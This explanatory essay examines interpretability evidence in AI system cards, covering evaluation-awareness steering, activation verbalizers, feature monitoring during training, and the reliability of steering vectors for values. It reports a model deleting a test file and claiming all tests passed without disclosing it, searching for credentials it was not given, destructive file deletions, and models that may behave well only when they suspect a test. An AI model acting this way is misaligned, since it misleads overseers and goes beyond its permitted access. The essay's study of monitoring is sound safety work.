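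| Behavior in the audit | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user with misuse | Among the largest increases | Largest increase |
| Following a harmful system prompt | Among the largest increases | Smaller increase |
| Deceiving users unprompted | Smaller increase | Smaller increase, with no transcript above 4 out of 10 |
| Self-preservation or power-seeking | Smaller increase | Limited effect |

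Anthropic offers two explanations for the result in Opus 4.6. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests suggest. Alternatively, it may detect misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real requests, and the steering disabled a working safeguard.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz comments that the second explanation shouldn't be very hard to test. One way would be to use genuine misuse attempts from the company's logs. If the model relies on this recognition in real use, readings along the vector should also be high on these attempts, and suppressing the vector should make the model comply more often. If the model suspects a test only when there is one, the readings should be low, and the unsteered model should already comply with these attempts more often than it does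 in the audit.

### Where the suppression changed nothing

Several other evaluations of Opus 4.6 gave more reassuring results. In scenarios where the model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone, misbehavior stayed close to zero under every vector, even when the model mentioned testing much less often. The model also kept resisting instructions to mislead users, and it didn't start flattering them. Anthropic also checked for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities, and found that suppressing evaluation awareness had no significant effect on the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions.

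These results are only reassuring if the steering actually stopped the model from recognising the tests. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe the activations at a single token in words. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's answer in each blackmail transcript and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. Without steering, a very high share of the transcripts showed unverbalized awareness. Steering reduced this share substantially, but it remained fairly high. The model may therefore still have recognised many of the scenarios as tests, which makes its good behavior in them weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

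The measure probably overstates how common this awareness is, because a transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 descriptions suggested awareness. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 2 per cent of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of transcripts with no awareness would still be counted as aware. Such errors wouldn't easily explain why the share fell under steering, but they make its absolute level hard to interpret.

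According to allthings.how, a technology website, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behavior more in Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in the series, than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, and the increase could still be small even if it was larger than before. In Mythos Preview, the rise in deception came from marginal changes in the scores, not from any serious lie.

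Even so, deception is harder to explain away than help with misuse. A model that suspects it is being tested might reasonably take that as a clue that the user has bad intentions, but it's much less clear why it would need that suspicion to be honest with an ordinary user.

### How often did Mythos Preview recognise a test?

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how common silent recognition is across its whole audit. It used the same kind of tool as before, now called an activation verbalizer, on the last token before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. Anthropic first removed transcripts whose scenarios mentioned evaluation or monitoring, since the verbalizer might only have picked up those words.

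Of the remaining turns, 83.0 per cent showed no sign of awareness, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed awareness, mostly unverbalized. Some unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7 per cent of whole conversations, a larger share because a single turn is enough for a conversation to count. It was especially common in scenarios about shutting the model down, giving it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high, or letting it discover wrongdoing during a routine task. These are among the situations where a developer most wants to know what the model would really do. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the alignment scores in these scenarios and in others.

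In one example, the model was acting as a credit union's assistant when a user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted that they might be suicidal. The model gently offered crisis-line numbers, and its written reasoning treated the user as someone who might be in distress, but the verbalizer's output described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

As a control, the researchers ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using the model for programming. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent, showed latent awareness of being tested, so most of the 7.6 per cent is unlikely to be random error.

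But the programming sessions not only are real but also cover different subjects from the audit. The words "crisis" and "uranium" appear often in published safety tests, so a verbalizer might mention evaluation whenever it detects such a topic. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A better control would use real conversations about suicide or weapons.

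A second measure gave only limited support. The researchers built a probe for evaluation awareness from prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test. They found it somewhat noisy, and its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. They have more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged, including the one at the credit union, but the weak correlation means that at least one method is a poor guide to how common the awareness is.

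### Monitoring features during training

Anthropic also used internal features to look for bad behavior while Mythos Preview was in training. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features for concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They regularly sampled transcripts from training, recorded each feature's highest activation, and flagged the transcript if any of these was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set.

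A deception feature can also be active when the model is only reading about deception. A system based on Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, and researchers read the most worrying of the rest. In one case, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched its computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. The model had been asked to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead.

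The second case might have looked harmless from the transcript alone, since the model completed the task. Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company sometimes fixed problems found this way, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

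These cases show that the method can find behavior worth investigating, but not how much it misses. The card contains no estimate of how many bad transcripts went unflagged, and a cut-off at the top 1 per cent doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. A fair comparison would be to give a second team the same number of transcripts, chosen by a language model that had read only the text, and count the problems each team found.

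A high reading also doesn't by itself show bad intentions. In one session, the model searched the computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. The model searched for credentials less often when researchers strongly amplified this feature, because it refused to continue, and also when they suppressed it, because the idea never arose. Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both a forbidden action and the judgement that the action is bad. If so, a high reading could mean either that the model is about to break a rule or that it is about to stop itself.

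Some of the most informative results came from emotions and personality traits with no obvious connection to rule-breaking. The researchers took real programming sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from just before that point. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration, paranoia or a cautious personality had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, so a developer who checked only features with alarming labels would have missed the connection.

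### A deleted test file

One training episode shows why these readings are both attractive and hard to interpret. Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, arguing that the ban on modifying test files didn't cover deleting them and that this file was outdated. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion.

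The written reasoning never mentioned grading. But just after the deletion, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "grading will check this" and descriptions of a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. Similar descriptions appeared on about 10 per cent of the tokens. Anthropic infers that the model was reasoning about a grader without writing it down. If so, its failure to mention the deletion looks more like concealment than carelessness.

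Other explanations are possible. According to the instructions, most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so it had information about grading from the start, which may have stayed in the activations without influencing the decision. The verbalizer, itself a version of Claude, could also have added details. If the activations encoded only that someone had deleted a test file, it might have filled in the worry about getting caught because such stories usually include it. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools of this kind picked up the relevant parts of a prompt but almost never their connection to the model's behavior.

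The sparse autoencoder had a feature for knowingly breaking rules that was active during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They trust the verbalizer here because its descriptions were persistent, and they suspect that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be true, but the feature could also be missing because the verbalizer was wrong. They didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did. They could start by removing the sentence about reward and rerunning the task, or by running the verbalizer on a transcript where the model only reads about another program deleting a test.

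Anthropic's interpretation of an episode from the training of Opus 4.6 had much better support. While solving a geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but wrote 48, and eventually blamed a demon. Anthropic traced the answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem, and the activation oracle described 48 as the standard answer. The researchers inferred that the model had memorised it. The training data independently supported this inference, because an error in the data had given the model a higher reward for answering 48. It is much harder to find a similar record for a supposed worry about graders.

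### How much weight does Anthropic give this evidence?

Anthropic treats its internal checks as supporting evidence. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk that Opus 4.6 might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It rates this risk "very low but not negligible". The argument rests on four claims about experience with earlier models and their training, the results of the alignment assessment, the model's inability to undermine that assessment, and its limited ability to reason without writing its steps down or to carry out long software tasks. "Exploratory interpretability investigations" are one of seven supports for the claim that the model cannot undermine the assessment.

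Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely it would be to succeed. The first estimate draws on behavioral audits, use within the company, checks of the training data, experience with earlier models and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Anthropic argues that if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared after release. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on recent models. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

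The safety verdict would probably be the same without the interpretability results. Giving those results little weight seems reasonable, because nobody has measured the tools' error rates well. Anthropic also struggled to trace changes in behavior to particular internal features when it tried to explain why some kinds of misbehavior, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common late in training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better because it turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behavior.

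Internal checks can provide evidence that other methods can't easily supply. Audits, use within the company and experience with earlier models all depend on models' visible behavior, so a model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being observed could make all three misleading. Internal checks can provide evidence about whether a model suspects this without saying so. If accurate, even a modest amount of such evidence may be more useful than another thousand audit transcripts.

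It's hard to tell how much any single finding has changed the overall risk assessment. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong review of a later model's system card, quotes Anthropic as saying that its assessment was unchanged, with the risk very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) at first described the alignment risk for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "low" in the system card's executive summary, then corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the card. Nobody outside the company can say what probability either phrase stands for, or what result would have changed the assessment.

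### Criticism from outside

The review *Claude Opus 4.8* also argues that the underlying risk keeps rising as models become more capable, until something goes wrong, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. Anthropic partly accepts the point. It gave less weight to experience with earlier models when assessing Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than usual.

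A more detailed critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but argues that some of its conclusions are more confident than the methods justify. It objects, among other things, that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Internal tools partly address this problem and are meant to catch cases like the deleted test file.

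The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. Anthropic's estimates depend heavily on the method. The blackmail test of Opus 4.6 gave very high rates when any of 50 tokens could count as a sign of awareness, while the audit of Mythos Preview gave 7.6 per cent of turns when only one token per turn could. Results conflict even for verbalized awareness, which anyone can read in the transcript. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that this model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, a tool for automated audits, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong.

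The most serious objection in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* is that the evaluators are mostly from the same model family as the model they evaluate. If two Claude models share a blind spot, comparing their judgments will not expose it. For example, if both consider a subtly manipulative answer normal, the audit will score it as harmless.

Internal checks don't fully avoid this problem. They measure activations instead of asking for an opinion, but they still rely on Claude at several points. The verbalizer for Mythos Preview was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and a Claude-based system decided which groups of flagged transcripts were uninteresting. For Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the oracle's descriptions. The autoencoder readings are more independent, but they still passed through the Claude-based filter before a person saw them.

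Anthropic also had a Claude model, Mythos Preview, critique a nearly final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7, according to allthings.how. Its response included three objections: the assessment had been put together under time pressure, questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and the evidence from use within the company was thinner than for some earlier models. These objections are sensible and show that a related model can find fault with an assessment, but not that it would detect a fault that both models share.

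A grader from another developer would help with this, as would having people read a random sample of transcripts without seeing Claude's scores. Anthropic's own researchers produced the interpretability results in these cards, and outsiders can't easily repeat them because ordinary customers don't have access to the models' activations. Anthropic could still publish the verbalizer's descriptions for a random set of tokens, including tokens from real conversations on sensitive subjects, so that others could estimate how often the descriptions mention a test when there isn't one.

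## What evidence would show that a feature controls a value?

A developer who reports that a feature controls a model's generosity could be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that changing the feature changes how much the model gives, on average, in some test. The strong claim is that the developer can use the feature to set how generous the model is, and that the setting will hold on new prompts, through long tasks, when a user asks for the opposite, and after further training. Steering experiments usually support the weak claim, but anyone relying on the model needs evidence for something closer to the strong one.

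Let g(x, α) be the amount the model gives on prompt x when a researcher steers it at strength α. The weak claim is that the average of g(x, α) − g(x, 0) over the test prompts is above zero. The strong claim is that for any target t within some range, some strength α brings g(x, α) close to t on nearly every prompt the model will receive.

Suppose steering raises the gift by 30 dollars on 60 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 20 dollars on the other 40. The average gift rises by 10 dollars, so the weak claim is true, even though steering made the model less generous on 40 of the prompts.

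### Eight tests for control

The most basic test is sufficiency, which means changing only the feature and seeing whether the behavior changes. If it does, the feature doesn't merely accompany the behavior, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had Llama-3.3-70B choose between 50 units of money for certain and an even chance of n units or nothing. A player who doesn't mind risk should switch to the gamble at n = 100, and the unsteered model switched at about 125. When they amplified two features related to risk, it began to switch soon after 50. But the feature that was most active under steering hadn't been among the ten most active when the model played normally. Steering may therefore have added a motive that had previously had little effect on the model's choices.

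Removing the feature tests whether the model depends on it. To remove a direction d of length 1, a researcher subtracts exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

In the toy model, the activation (2.5, 3.1, 2.2) has a component of 3.98 along the sharing direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the feature reduces that component to zero and leaves about (0.11, −0.08, 2.2). Subtracting a fixed 6 times the direction would leave (−1.1, −1.7, 2.2), with a component of about −2. Because this pushes the activation in the opposite direction, a resulting change in behavior wouldn't show that the model needed the feature.

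A removal test can also miss features that matter, because others may compensate. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, labeled as philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength filled the recipes with placeholder text. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount of each feature, which isn't a clean removal. Still, the result is a reason to remove related features together before concluding that a model doesn't need them.

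The next test is whether more steering produces more of the behavior. This rules out an effect that is all-or-nothing, or one that appears only when the output breaks down. In the lottery, Fan and colleagues found that telling the model it was "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes as small as 20 to 25 units. Steering allowed finer adjustment. Moderate steering moved the prize at which the model started to gamble to about 75 units, and stronger steering moved it to between 65 and 70.

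The steering strengths tested should also be related to the activation differences that occur without steering. *Social Priors* (2026) compares trained versions of Qwen3-32B, labelled Prosocial and Antisocial, whose activations differ along six emotion directions. Steering by up to four times the measured gap changed the amounts transferred in trust games by at most $0.13, and stronger steering changed them more. Sufficiently strong steering along the emotion directions can therefore affect transfers, but a gap of the size found between the models probably explains little of any difference in how they behave.

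A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to steer along random directions that distort the activations to the same extent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for their three features. Suppressing all three together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. But the random directions still reduced the variety of words by about a third, so a comparison with only an unsteered model could attribute general effects of steering to the features.

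Four more tests bear on the strong claim:

- A prompting baseline shows whether a plain instruction would have worked as well.
- Results for each input show whether a favourable average hides reversals.
- Transfer to new tasks shows whether the effect depends on one format.
- Persistence shows whether the effect survives long tasks, contrary instructions and later training.

The table applies all eight tests to the two studies that steered generosity.

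| Test | Failure it excludes | Zhang and colleagues (Llama) | Sun and Zhang (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The feature only accompanies giving | Passed | Passed |
| Removal | The model doesn't need the feature | Not reported | Not reported |
| Graded response | A switch, or a breakdown | Passed | Passed upwards, failed downwards |
| Matched random directions | Any push of that size would do | Not reported | Not reported |
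| Prompting baseline | An instruction would do as well | Not reported | Not reported |
| Each input | The average hides reversals | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transfer | The effect depends on one task | Passed in related games | Passed for altruism, mixed for forgiveness |
| Persistence | The effect wears off or is overridden | Not reported | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues drew their random comparison set from features that had already passed their screen, so it is unclear whether an arbitrary vector of the same length as their steering vector would also change how much the model gives. Both studies used prompts that told the model to be generous or selfish, but neither compared the effects of these prompts and steering on the same task.

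The two studies therefore support the weak claim fairly well but leave most of the strong claim untested. The most important untested part may be persistence. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that all their altruism games were single encounters between strangers. A test of persistence could have a steered model divide money over 50 rounds while another player repeatedly urges it to keep everything. The researchers could then fine-tune the model on unrelated material and apply the old vector again. The vector may fail at that stage, because the preference probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on Qwen barely worked after they fine-tuned the model to be a sadist.

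Steering also lasts only while someone applies the vector, so it can control a model's choices without giving the model a lasting tendency. That may be enough for a developer who runs the model, but not for one who releases its weights, because others can run the model without the vector.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a vector passed all eight tests, what it represents would still be uncertain. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers and its output depends only on the first. Adding (2, 0, 0) raises the output by 2, and so does adding (2, 5, 0), so no test of the output can distinguish these vectors. The steering direction is therefore non-identifiable, the statistical term for a quantity that the available data can't determine.

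The two vectors do give different measurements. With both vectors rescaled to length 1, an unsteered activation of (1, −3, 0) measures 1 along the first and (2 × 1 + 5 × −3) / √29, or about −2.4, along the second. If both vectors were labeled "generosity", the first would indicate a generous model and the second a selfish one, even though they steer equally well.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to real models. For a small push, the change in the output is roughly proportional to the vector added:

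o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x, 0, 0) + αJ(x)v

Here o is the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens (the logits), and J(x), the Jacobian, is a table of how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes. In the toy example, J is simply (1, 0, 0). Now suppose some vector v₀, such as (0, 5, 0), has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so there are infinitely many such vectors. The theorem states that this happens whenever the rank of J, which is the number of independent directions that affect the output, is smaller than the number of dimensions in the activation.

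The algebra is correct, but it's less clear that real models meet its conditions. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so every direction may have at least a slight effect on some token's score. In that case the vectors are only approximately equivalent. J also changes with the prompt, but the proof needs a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt. A direction that makes no difference in the Dictator Game could matter in a conversation about medicine. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove the result only for the linear approximation and leave the exact case to future work.

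They also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each trait vector, then used automatic trait classifiers to compare answers steered with the original and altered vectors. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. However, this small difference is only informative if steering itself had a clear effect. And if the original vector was much longer than 1, the addition hardly changed it.

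A second experiment compared the usual vectors, which are differences between average activations, with vectors along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in quite different directions, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The pair at −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama. It would be surprising if both vectors made text more positive to the same degree, so neither may have changed it much.

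Other results fit the theorem less well. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried different sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. They also measured the logits directly, this time adding a perpendicular vector as long as the original. If this addition had no effect on the output, the logits would not move. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the logits by 44 units, and the addition moved them by another 41. For truthfulness, the figures were 113 and 118.

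They stress that in Qwen the addition moved the logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as switching to an unrelated random vector did. But geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because the original vector and the sum are one vector's length apart, while two perpendicular vectors of equal length are 1.41 lengths apart (1 / 1.41 = 0.71). So we would expect Qwen's figures if the model ignored none of these directions.

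So the experiments suggest that different vectors can have similar effects on the one trait a researcher measures, but they don't establish that the vectors are interchangeable in all their effects. Braun (2025) provides independent support for the similarity on a measured trait. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, he made vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

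Successful steering can therefore support the claim that a direction controls generosity without showing what the direction represents. Llama's vector could combine generosity with something that doesn't affect the size of a gift, and the games wouldn't reveal it. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by checking whether readings along the vector predict what unsteered models do, since (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 0) would then give different predictions. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest adding assumptions such as sparsity when extracting vectors, but they haven't tested whether this works.

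### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering can backfire on individual inputs, and Tan and colleagues (2024) found that it doesn't work at all for some behaviors. To find out why steering fails, Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality.

Braun's first predictor, directional agreement, is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of contrasting examples. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose one behavior has two example pairs with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another has two with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both behaviors have the steering vector (1, 0), but the agreement is about 0.995 for the first and 0.32 for the second, because the second behavior's differences point far from the average. Behaviors with higher agreement responded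 more reliably to steering.

Steering also tended to work better when the activations for positive and negative examples were more separable, meaning they overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a behavior doesn't correspond to a single straight direction, because the method pushes every activation in the same direction.

Whether a single direction exists is a particular concern for values, because a model may represent giving money, volunteering time and sharing credit differently. Before steering, researchers could check whether different examples of altruism give similar directions. Zhang and colleagues' nine prompt pairs would probably agree closely because they are nearly identical to one another, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Sun and Zhang's 50 moral dilemmas are more varied, so agreement among them would be better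 evidence of one general direction for altruism.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), a study of 50 behaviors, appears to contradict Braun. It found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked in Llama-3.1-8B (correlation −0.045). But separability depends on the spread of each group as well as the distance between them. Two groups whose averages are 4 units apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 8, while groups only 2 units apart hardly overlap if each has a spread of 0.5. The studies also measured success differently. Braun used choices between two answers, while Bas and Novak used ratings of open-ended text. Braun's predictors may still fail on open-ended text, which is closer to how people use these models.

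### Steering compared with prompting

Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model which character to play. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For misaligned behaviors such as deception and sycophancy, the averages were 71.3 and 69.4. Prompting was much better for stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates (88.7 against 67.1) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (89.1 against 51.4). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone. Generosity is more like a personality trait, so these results are mildly encouraging for steering it.

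However, the steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4, and their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for both prompted models. An answer can therefore show a trait strongly without answering the question. These averages include trials at strengths that were far too high, so they overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. Still, as steering strength increased, relevance and coherence fell steadily, while expression of the trait generally peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined.

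AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, takes this cost into account. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer that ignores the instruction scores zero however well it expresses the concept. By this standard, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed steering with sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* disputes this in its subtitle, "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". In its method, the researcher sets a feature's strength to a chosen value instead of simply adding to it, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was.

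Part of this disagreement may depend on which features researchers choose. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's certainty about its next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent compared with selecting features by the output score that Arad and colleagues had proposed. An autoencoder can therefore score poorly because researchers picked the wrong features from it.

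Comparisons between steering and prompting also depend on the quality of the prompt. Besides a one-line persona, Fan and colleagues gave the model six worked examples with reasoning and varied how many of them chose the target action. In the lottery, this gave no control, because the model switched to the gamble at between 97 and 101 units regardless of how many examples chose the target action. In the Ultimatum Game, where the model decides whether to accept an offer, the same method gradually moved the lowest offer it accepted between about 10 and 40 units. So steering's advantage in fine adjustment depended on the task. A study that compares a carefully tuned vector with a one-sentence instruction is likely to favour steering.

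### When a label doesn't match the effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a label based on the texts that most strongly activate a feature describes when the feature is active, which may differ from what the feature causes. They also argue that steering the feature at a single strength isn't enough to determine what it causes.

The main example is the Qwen feature labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. According to the label, amplifying the feature should have kept that rate high, but the disclaimers disappeared at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model began to sound like a contemplative philosopher. When a similar feature was suppressed in Gemma-2-2B, the model spoke as a collective "we" instead of giving the disclaimer.

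It is hard to say how common such changes are. Only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent, though Gemma's stayed coherent when they changed. When the researchers screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features, they found no further coherent example, because the text had usually degraded by the time its style changed. The usual automatic checks, which look for repeated phrases and abnormal length, missed much of this damage. They detected no degeneration in some cases where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

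Wang and colleagues tested the link between labels and steering more broadly with 90 autoencoders trained on three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They ranked the autoencoders by interpretability and by steering score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of autoencoders and 0 if they agree on half. The coefficient was 0.30, so the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. After they selected the features with the largest effects, it was about zero. Such selection can weaken a correlation by reducing variation, but even 0.30 is too low for a clear label to be a good guide to control.

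Researchers can also mislabel a probe's training examples. Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers in the Ultimatum Game "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". But rejecting an offer costs the responder money, so a perfectly selfish player would accept anything above zero. The model's choice also depended on the size of the offer, which varied between trials, so the probe may have learned to recognise large offers. A vector from this probe could make the model accept more often without making it more altruistic.

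A more useful label would state what activates a feature and how the model's behavior changes at each steering strength. For the altruism vector in Qwen, the label would include the unexpected rise in gifts under strong negative steering.

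## What else changes when one value is steered?

Even a label like that would cover only the behavior the researcher set out to change. A developer who steers a customer service model towards generosity wants it to give fair refunds more readily. If the steering also makes the model skip identity checks or tell customers whatever they want to hear, the developer has made the model more generous but still can't control how it is generous.

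In experiments on values, stronger steering along Gemma's preference vector also made the assistant comply with harmful requests, and steering with Llama's generosity vector may have changed how the model invests. The researchers checked only a few behaviors in each case, so they could have missed other side effects.

### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

A more systematic approach is to steer each behavior on a list in turn and measure many others each time. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this with 67 behaviors in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). The list includes empathy, strictness in refusing requests, thoroughness, disclosing uncertainty, and initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for). Most of these are habits of answering rather than values, but a developer would want to protect many of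 them while steering a value.

For each behavior, the researchers built a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts that did or didn't call for it. They kept the vectors that reliably changed their own behavior, which left 47 to 52 per model. They then steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, including ambiguous requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline harmful questions. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4. A straight line fitted to the scores shows how fast behavior j changes as the strength of vector i increases, and multiplying its slope by the range of strengths gives the side effect:

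Δᵢⱼ = (width of the range for i) × (average slope of j's score)

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model. Steering one behavior therefore changed 22 to 33 others on average. The number varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, the initiative vector affected 36 other behaviors, while the vector for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

Most effects were small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, measured from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. Steering the unsteered model in only one direction would produce roughly half of that. But a tenth of the significant effects in the two larger models were large, exceeding three-quarters of a point.

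Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general. But the control covered only six combinations with a single random seed, so it is weak evidence for a matrix with thousands of entries.

The scores also depend on the judge. A second language model from another developer ranked the answers very similarly. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the most important behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met the preset standard for agreement on only four, including empathy and detecting harmful intent. This check was small, with 20 answers per behavior, but it leaves open whether people would notice all the side effects the judge reported.

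### One pattern behind most of the effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Mathematically, this means that one number for each vector and one for each measured behavior go a long way towards reproducing the whole table:

Δᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

Suppose a is 0.5 for the vector for using analogies, and b is 1 for initiative and −0.8 for punchiness. Under this pattern, steering towards analogies should raise initiative by 0.5 points and lower punchiness by 0.4. Steering with a vector whose a is negative should lower initiative and raise punchiness.

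Ong and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. An elaborate model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains the background, while a terse one briefly answers only what the user asked. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards adding security protections to code also raised its initiative by 0.92 points.

Vectors that lengthened the answers tended to have a high a, with a correlation of about 0.93, but the pattern doesn't arise just because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the pattern explained an even larger share of the remaining variance, between 71 and 76 per cent. Similar definitions don't fully explain the overlap either, because in answers from the unsteered models, the largest pattern among the 67 scores explained no more than 10 per cent.

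Studies that steer a value and judge the result from free-form answers may mistake other changes for a change in that value. A vector for benevolence, for example, could make a model explain more, offer more help and ask more follow-up questions, and a judge might read all of this as kindness. Researchers could check for this by steering towards elaboration alone and measuring how much the benevolence rating rises.

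Roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this pattern. The effects on safety-related behaviors largely followed the pattern in Qwen but mostly didn't in the two Gemma models. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector that leaves refusals intact in one model family will do so in another.

### Can side effects be forecast?

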